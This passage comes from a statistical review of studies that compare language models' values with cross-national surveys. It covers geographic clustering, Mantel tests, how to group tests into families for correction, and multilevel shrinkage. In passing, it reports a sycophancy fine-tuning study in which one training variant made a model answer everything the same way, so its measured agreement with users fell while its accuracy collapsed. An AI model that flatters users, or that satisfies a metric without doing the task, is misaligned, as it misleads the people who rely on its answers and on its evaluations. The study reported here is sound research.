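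Simple controls helped only partly. Comparing countries within the same continent reduced the false-positive rate from 77% to 35%, and comparing those within the same language family reduced it from 36% only to 32%. The models that worked best set an expected similarity for each pair of countries, based on the distance between them or the relatedness of their languages. Those based on language removed the excess false positives from shared ancestry, but those based on distance still gave 23% false positives when location had a strong influence.

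Claessens and colleagues applied these models to 12 published correlations, all originally significant. After the controls, the intervals for four of the six correlations on economic development and two of the six on cultural values included zero. Many of the estimates also shrank, some by as much as half, so wider intervals only partly explain the change.

A Mantel test has the same weakness. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated unrelated variables at 50 places, with nearby places tending to have similar values. At the highest level of similarity they tried, between 25% and 40% of the tests were significant at the 0.05 level. This happens because the test compares the observed correlation with correlations computed after shuffling one variable among the places. Shuffling breaks any link between the two variables, but it also removes the shuffled variable's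 regional clusters, and two clustered variables match by chance more often than a clustered and a scattered one.

Controlling for geographic distance barely helped in these simulations, because real clustering is more complicated than a steady increase in difference with distance. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, which used Mantel tests to compare languages, reports that some researchers find the false-positive rate acceptable, particularly for data that exist only as distances, while others find that the tests miss real associations. Guillot and Rousset themselves accept the test when at least one of the two variables has no spatial clustering.

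That exception does not apply to *The Culture Within*. In the three models, countries in the same region were 19% to 28% closer than countries in different regions, and the survey distances also increased with geographic distance. Arif and colleagues controlled for regions and subregions, which is stronger than controlling for distance alone, but Claessens and colleagues' results for continents suggest it is not enough. The p-values of 0.0005 are therefore probably too low.

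It is hard to say how much too low the p-values are. If clustering doubled the spread of chance correlations, a test at the 0.05 level would have a false-positive rate of about 33%, in the middle of Guillot and Rousset's range. A correlation that only just exceeded all 2,000 shuffles would typically be about 3.4 standard deviations from zero by the original calculation, but only 1.7 after the doubling, which is not significant in a two-sided test. Of the three correlations, Qwen's 0.44 after removing geography is the most likely to remain significant with a better control.

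Whether a study should control for geography depends on its claim. Neighbouring countries tend to have similar values, and a model that has learned this has learned something true. If the claim is only that the models' distances resemble the survey's in these 43 countries, the uncontrolled correlations are the right test. But Arif and colleagues also conclude that the models capture cultural similarity that location does not explain, and that conclusion requires a control for geography that works.

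The 16 languages in *Clash of Languages* have the same problem. Amayuelas and colleagues tried to avoid a sample dominated by Indo-European languages and included nine families, but eight of the 16 are Indo-European. If the 16 carried only as much information as 12 unrelated languages, the power to detect a true correlation of 0.5 in a single test would fall from 51% to 38%.

Models can also be related to one another. Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models and found that those whose neutral points depended more on language treated the two sides of a topic less evenly (correlation −0.65, p = 0.03). The two Cohere models both scored low on even-handedness, and the two Mistral models both scored high. Averaging each developer's models leaves nine units and a correlation of −0.66, but the p-value rises to 0.054. The researchers had already warned that 11 models could not establish the relationship.

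### Matching an order and matching distances

The two studies also test different claims. Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether models lean further towards one side of a topic in languages whose speakers hold particular views. Their correlations have a direction, and each concerns one topic. Arif and colleagues tested whether a model treats two countries as similar when their people give similar answers, over all 35 numbers at once. This uses much more information about each country, so even a modest correlation can stand out from the shuffles. But a match in distances says nothing about direction, as three invented countries show:

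| Country | Survey score | Model score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 1 |

The distances between the countries are 1, 3 and 4 in both columns. The two sets of distances therefore correlate perfectly, but the scores themselves correlate at −1 because the model puts the countries in reverse order.

*The Culture Within* therefore cannot show that a model associates the right values with each country. The model's hidden states could reflect other things it has learned about countries, such as their wealth, religion or food, if countries that are alike in these ways also give similar survey answers. If *Clash of Languages* covered enough languages, its correlations for single topics could show which values match.

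A study with very few units provides little evidence even when it compares the distances between them. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings in nine languages with differences in corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. The nine languages gave 36 pairs, and a Mantel test on ambiguous scenarios found a correlation of 0.158 (p = 0.206). The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no association by only about two to one, which the paper fairly calls "anecdotal" evidence.

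The same study used Fisher's z to compare the correlations for ambiguous and explicit scenarios and reported a significant difference (p = 0.036). The standard version of that test assumes independent observations. If the calculation used all 36 language pairs as its sample size, it counted each language eight times, and the p-value is too low. Shuffling the languages and recalculating the difference each time would have avoided this problem.

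## Which tests to count together, and whether to correct at all

Every correction depends on how many tests a researcher counts as one family. In the appendix of the earliest study, one of the 15 significant correlations remains significant after correction if each table is treated as its own family, and none does if all 180 tests are treated as one family. This choice matters less in most of the other studies because they have a larger problem.

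| Study and comparison | Units | Tests | Significant | Expected by chance | Left after correction | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, main results | 13 countries | 51 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | Few units |
| Arora and colleagues, appendix | 13 countries, 6 dimensions or 11 categories | 180 | 15 | 9 | 1 by table, 0 overall | Number of tests |
| Arora and colleagues, models with one another | 13 countries | 51 | 16 | 2.6 | 5 (Benjamini-Hochberg), 2 (Bonferroni) | Dependence: shared translations |
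| Ramezani and Xu, pooled | 1,028 pairs from 19 topics | 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 1 | Dependence: shared topics |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, pooled | Pairs from 19 topics | 19 | 15 | 1 | 3 | Dependence: shared topics |
| Ramezani and Xu, spreads | 19 or 8 topics | 12 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 (Benjamini-Hochberg), 1 (Holm) | Few units |
| Meijer and colleagues, spreads | 19 or 8 topics | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Few units |
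| Khan and colleagues, cover letters | Ratings of letters | 24 | 14 | 1.2 | At least 13 (Benjamini-Hochberg), 11 (Bonferroni) | Noisy scores |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | 16 languages | 11 | None after correction | 0.55 | 0 | Few units |
| Arif and colleagues | 903 pairs from 43 countries | 6 | 6 | 0.3 | 6 | Dependence: neighbouring countries |

For the two pooled comparisons, the count after correction adjusts first for the shared topics, using the illustrative effective sample size of 37, and then for the number of tests, using Holm's rule. Arif and colleagues' six p-values pass every correction, but they are probably too low because of regional clustering. Correcting for the number of tests changes the outcome only in the first study's appendix and, under Holm's rule, for Ramezani and Xu's spreads.

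### Three ways to form a family

Recent papers on language models have grouped their tests very differently. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained small models to stop changing their answers to suit a user's stated opinion. They treated all 166 tests as one family because they considered the false discovery rate a property of everything a paper reports. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 77 tests remained significant. If there were no real effects, about eight of the 166 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. On average, no more than about four of the 77 should be false positives.

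One of the 77 results is misleading for a different reason. A variant of the training made the model give the same answer to nearly everything. Such a model doesn't change its answer under pressure, so its measured tendency to agree with users fell significantly, while its accuracy under that pressure fell by 25 percentage points. Mytsyk and colleagues flagged the result. No correction could have removed it, because the drop in measured agreement was real and only its interpretation was wrong.

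Ajayi and colleagues instead made a separate family for each of 16 model configurations. Each family had 100 tests of whether the strength of a statement's wording helped predict how often the model chose it. About 95% of the 1,600 tests passed, so the grouping hardly mattered. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 85 of the 100 passed, which puts the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold at 0.0425. Merging all the tests would have raised it only to about 0.0475.

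The correction method would have mattered far more. Each p-value came from 200 shuffles, which cannot properly give a value below 1/201, or 0.005. The Bonferroni threshold for 100 tests is 0.0005, so no result could have passed. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, results with p-values of 0.005 can pass if at least ten of the 100 tests have them.

In the third paper, *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models to rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were, and compared each rating with a measure of the same state taken from the model's internal activity. Eight models, four ratings and four internal measures give 128 pairs. In 32 of them the rating and the measure concern the same state, and Martorell and Bianchi tested these as a family of 32 at each point in the conversation. For the 96 mismatched pairs, they ran two regressions to test whether a rating follows another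 state's internal measure more closely when the two states' measures are similar. The regressions defined similarity differently, and each covered all 96 pairs with a single test. An appendix lists the family of two to 32 tests behind each mark of significance in the main figures, so readers can regroup the results.

### What merging and splitting do

With Bonferroni or Holm, a larger family always means stricter thresholds, but the number of countries needed grows slowly. To detect a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power, a study needs about 29 countries for one test. With Bonferroni, it needs about 48 for a family of 11, 56 for a family of 33 and 69 for a family of 166.

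In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applied the same reasoning to public rankings of language models. Even without correction, 11 of 40 comparisons on one leaderboard and four of nine comparisons between neighbouring ranks on another had too few questions to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power. Ranking ten models involves 45 pairwise comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them slightly more than doubles the number of questions needed.

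With Benjamini-Hochberg, merging families of tests can make a result more or less likely to stay significant, depending on the p-values added. Martorell and Bianchi found 15 significant associations among 32 when they measured the internal state before asking for the rating. The weakest, for impulsivity in Qwen 7B, has a p-value of roughly 0.02, judging by its confidence interval. They repeated the 32 tests twice, once measuring the state just after the question and once at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. The table shows the approximate effect of merging these families.

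| Family | Tests | Significant | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 32 | 15 | 0.023 |
| Before and just after the question | 64 | 34 | 0.027 |
| Before the question and at the next reply | 64 | 19 | 0.015 |

The tests just after the question produced many small p-values, so including them would relax the threshold. The tests at the next reply produced few, so including them would probably make the Qwen result non-significant, although the evidence for it would be the same.

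This borrowing can mislead readers. Suppose a researcher tests three models on 11 categories each. Model A has ten strong, real correlations, and models B and C have none. If all 33 tests form one family, model A's significant results raise the threshold to about 0.017. The chance that B or C gets at least one false positive is then about 31%, if the tests are independent. With a separate family for each model, it is about 10%. The merged analysis still keeps the expected share of false results low, because one false result among 11 is a small share, but someone who reads only about model B gets little protection. The same problem affects Mytsyk and colleagues' family of 166 tests. Two of their five base models each improved significantly on two of seven measures of how long a model holds its position, and the threshold for those results was as high as 0.023 largely because other models also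 had significant results. In a family of seven with only two significant results, the threshold would be 0.014.

Splitting the tests into smaller families has the opposite risk, which is more chance findings. Each family has its own 5% risk of a chance finding, and these risks add up across families just as they do across separate tests. Treating every test as its own family is the same as not correcting at all.

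The family of tests counted together should include every test that could have supported the claim. A match in any model or category would support the claim that "language models reflect human values in some areas", so all of those tests belong in one family. Someone who reports on each model separately can reasonably use one family per model, provided that the summary does not single out the one model that matched.

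Researchers also need to decide which tests to count together before they see the p-values. Suppose the smallest of 33 p-values is 0.004. With a Bonferroni correction, it is not significant in a family of 33, where the threshold is 0.0015, but it is significant in a family of 11, where the threshold is 0.0045, or in a family of three that covers one category across all the models. Each grouping is defensible, so a researcher who chooses afterwards can nearly always find one that makes the result significant. The stated 5% error rate then no longer holds, because it assumes that the grouping was chosen without looking at the results.

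### Benjamini-Hochberg when tests depend on one another

Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the Benjamini-Hochberg method also works under a condition called positive regression dependence. Roughly, a larger result on any test without a real association must never make larger results on the other tests less likely. One-sided tests with normally distributed, positively correlated statistics satisfy this condition. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the theorem, and their tests plausibly meet the condition, since all are one-sided and those within a training run share questions and a starting model.

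Correlations between models and surveys fit the condition less well, because researchers usually test them in both directions and two categories may be negatively related across countries. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that a stricter version works under any dependence between tests. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.0 for 11 tests and 4.1 for 33. With 33 tests, the threshold for the smallest p-value is about 0.0004, stricter than Bonferroni's 0.0015. If a study has only one or two strong results, Holm's rule is safer and more powerful than this version.

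The guarantee also holds only on average over many studies, and false positives from related tests come in clusters, so the 77 results that Mytsyk and colleagues kept could include far more than four false ones.

### Corrections at small samples

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated corrections for the related problem of comparing average scores across three to 20 groups, such as models that answered the same questions. With 15 yes-or-no scores per group and no real differences, Bonferroni and Holm produced at least one false positive in 0.2% of the simulated studies and Benjamini-Hochberg in 0.3%, compared with a target of 5%.

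Most of this caution comes from the underlying test. With so few yes-or-no scores, p-values come in large steps, and a single uncorrected comparison with 20 scores had a false-positive rate of 0.9%, compared with 4.8% for continuous scores. Country scores are mostly continuous, so corrected tests on them should come closer to the 5% limit than these simulations did.

In the yes-or-no simulations, the error rate of Benjamini-Hochberg stayed below 5% at every sample size up to 1,000, with a maximum of 4.1%. This is reassuring about dependence between tests, because comparisons between groups do not all satisfy Benjamini and Yekutieli's condition: if group A scores high by chance, the difference A minus B rises but C minus A falls. The result covers only the case where no group truly differs.

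Power depended little on which standard correction Arawjo used. Averaged over sample sizes from 15 to 1,000, the chance of showing that the best group differed from every other was 21% with Bonferroni, 22% with Holm and 26% with Benjamini-Hochberg. The number of units, such as countries, matters much more. For a true correlation of 0.5 across 15 countries, Fisher's method gives a power of 48% for a single test, 17% for one of 11 tests corrected with Bonferroni and 10% for one of 33.

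For samples below 30, Arawjo recommends a procedure by Juliet Shaffer, which improves on Holm's by using logical links between comparisons. For example, if group A differs from group B, a third group cannot equal both. Correlations with separate survey categories have no such links, so for them Shaffer's procedure is the same as Holm's. For samples of 30 or more, Arawjo prefers the Romano-Wolf method, a resampling procedure related to Westfall-Young, because it uses the dependence between tests.

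Resampling can fail badly in small samples. One resampling method produces a set of confidence intervals that should all contain the true differences at once 95% of the time. With 15 yes-or-no scores, they did so only 78% of the time. The figure was 99% for continuous scores, so the problem seems to come from lopsided yes-or-no data, in which a resampled group may not vary at all. Shuffling countries should be safer, but Arawjo's software reports no statistics for samples below 15, and the first study had only 13 countries.

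### Tests that never reach the paper

A correction can account only for the tests a researcher discloses. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that even a researcher who runs a single analysis in good faith may have chosen it because of the data. If the results had looked different, another prompt, scoring rule or set of countries would have seemed just as natural. The p-value is valid only if the researcher would have run the same analysis whatever the data showed.

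Comparing models with surveys involves many choices about the analysis. A researcher might consider three ways to score the answer words, two prompt templates and two treatments of missing answers, which makes 12 versions of one correlation. If there is no real association, the chance that at least one version is significant at the 5% level is between 5% and 46%, depending on how much the versions overlap. Trying several models and reporting only the one that matched is another such choice, and so is leaving a failed study unpublished.

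Even the choice between two standard tests can decide whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. In Kotawala's example, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B differ by 0.46 percentage points on a benchmark of about 10,000 questions. The usual approximate test gives a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version gives 0.054.

These choices are easier to judge when researchers disclose them. Mytsyk and colleagues' automatic rule for ending training selected a version of Phi-3 that gave the same answer with or without pressure from the user. The researchers replaced it with an earlier version after looking at its accuracy, and they marked the affected results in their table, so readers can discount them. Ramezani and Xu's appendix likewise shows that their second template gave much weaker correlations than the first. Arif and colleagues went further and used a separate set of scenarios to choose which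 layers of the models to study.

### The case against correcting

Some statisticians and epidemiologists think researchers should not correct at all. Kenneth Rothman, in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990), argued that corrections reduce false positives only by making researchers miss more real findings. He also rejected what he saw as the premise of corrections, that chance is the first explanation for everything scientists observe. He thought research assumes that nature follows regular laws, and that scientists should follow up leads even if some turn out to be wrong.

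In *What's Wrong with Bonferroni Adjustments* (1998), Thomas Perneger objected that a correction makes the meaning of one result depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. A correlation between a model and a survey on religious values would count as evidence in a paper about religion but not in a paper that also covered migration and security. He also thought it arbitrary which tests are counted as one family, since a family might include unpublished tests or tests in other papers on the same data. He advised researchers to describe which tests they ran and why.

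The objection about missed findings is strongest for small studies. Suppose that five of 51 true correlations are 0.5 and the rest are zero.

| Countries | Correction | Real correlations found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | None | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 13 | Bonferroni | 0.3 | Fewer than 0.1 |
| 60 | None | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 60 | Bonferroni | 4.0 | Fewer than 0.1 |

With 13 countries, more than half of the significant results are false without a correction, and there is usually nothing to report after one. With 60 countries, the correction removes nearly all the false findings and about one real one. Rothman's trade-off is therefore real, but its size depends on the sample. If a correction would leave a study with nothing to report, the study was probably too small to give trustworthy positive results without one.

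Perneger's point about the meaning of a result holds when the researcher had reason to single out that result beforehand. It fails when the correlation on religious values is in the abstract because it was the largest of 51, since the largest of many chance results usually looks impressive. Stating the claim first also makes the choice of family less arbitrary, because the claim gives a reason to prefer one family of tests over another, though reasonable people may still disagree about borderline tests.

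Ralf Bender and Stefan Lange argued in *Adjusting for Multiple Testing* (2001) that the need for a correction depends on a study's purpose. A study that combines several tests into one final conclusion is confirmatory and needs a correction. An exploratory study looks for ideas worth testing and can do without one if it is clearly labelled as exploratory. By that standard, the 15 significant correlations in the first study's appendix would be reasonable ideas to test further, but they would not support a statement that models reflect particular values.

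Confirming a correlation requires new data, which is hard to get when the units are countries. A researcher with 64 countries could search for promising categories in half of them and test the best one in the other half. If the true correlation is 0.5, the final test has about 84% power, assuming the search picked the right category. Testing all 11 categories on all 64 countries with a Bonferroni correction has about 93% power for the same correlation. Splitting the countries is worthwhile mainly when the search covers choices that are hard to count, such as the wording of prompts. Neighbouring countries should be in the same half, or the second half will partly repeat the first.

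### Pulling estimates towards their mean

Sander Greenland and James Robins replied to Rothman in 1991. They agreed that researchers who only report their data don't need corrections, but recommended adjusting the estimates themselves when the data must guide decisions. Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima developed a similar idea in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012). A Bonferroni correction widens the interval around each estimate without moving the estimate. A multilevel model assumes the true values come from a common population and moves the noisy estimates towards its mean. Extreme estimates move the most, which counteracts the exaggeration from picking out the largest.

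For correlations, the calculation works on Fisher's z scale. Let σ be the standard error of each category's estimate, τ the standard deviation of the true values between categories and μ their mean. The adjusted estimate is

μ + (z − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If the true differences between categories are large compared with the noise, the fraction is near 1 and the estimates barely move. If they are small, the fraction is near 0 and every estimate ends up close to the mean.

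The correlations between the model mBERT and the 11 World Values Survey categories are a real example. With 13 countries, σ is 0.316, so noise alone would produce a variance (σ²) of about 0.1. The 11 estimates have a mean of 0.154 on the z scale and a variance of only 0.058, so the simplest estimate of τ is zero. All 11 categories then get the same correlation, 0.15. The table also shows the results if τ is assumed to be 0.2, which pulls the estimates less strongly toward their mean.

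| Category | Published correlation | Adjusted, τ = 0.2 | Adjusted, τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Security | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Political culture | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Social values | −0.34 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

For science and technology, the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.82 originally, and from −0.06 to 0.54 with τ at 0.2 and the mean treated as known. The adjusted interval is narrower because the model uses the other ten categories as evidence about this one. It still includes zero, but a correlation of 0.8 is no longer plausible. The published table seems to show that mBERT matches people on science and mismatches them on social values, but the multilevel model provides no evidence for that contrast.

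These gains depend on three assumptions. The first is that, before seeing the data, nobody had reason to expect a higher correlation in one category than in another. A researcher who expected mBERT to do better on topics that Wikipedia covers well would need to build that into the model. The second is that a positive correlation means agreement in every category, which is uncertain here because the questions may not all run in the same direction. The third is that the true correlations follow a normal distribution, which makes an exceptional category unlikely. If a category really is exceptional, the model will pull its estimate too far towards the rest.

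The simple formula also treats the errors in the 11 estimates as independent, although all the estimates come from the same 13 countries. Correlated errors make the estimates look more alike than independent errors would, which may partly explain why τ came out at zero. A fuller model can include this dependence, but fitting it requires each country's scores. It would also treat τ as uncertain, since 11 categories are too few to estimate it well. If τ were 0.2, increasing the number of countries from 13 to 60 would raise the fraction in the formula from 0.29 to 0.70, and each category's estimate would then depend mostly on its own data.
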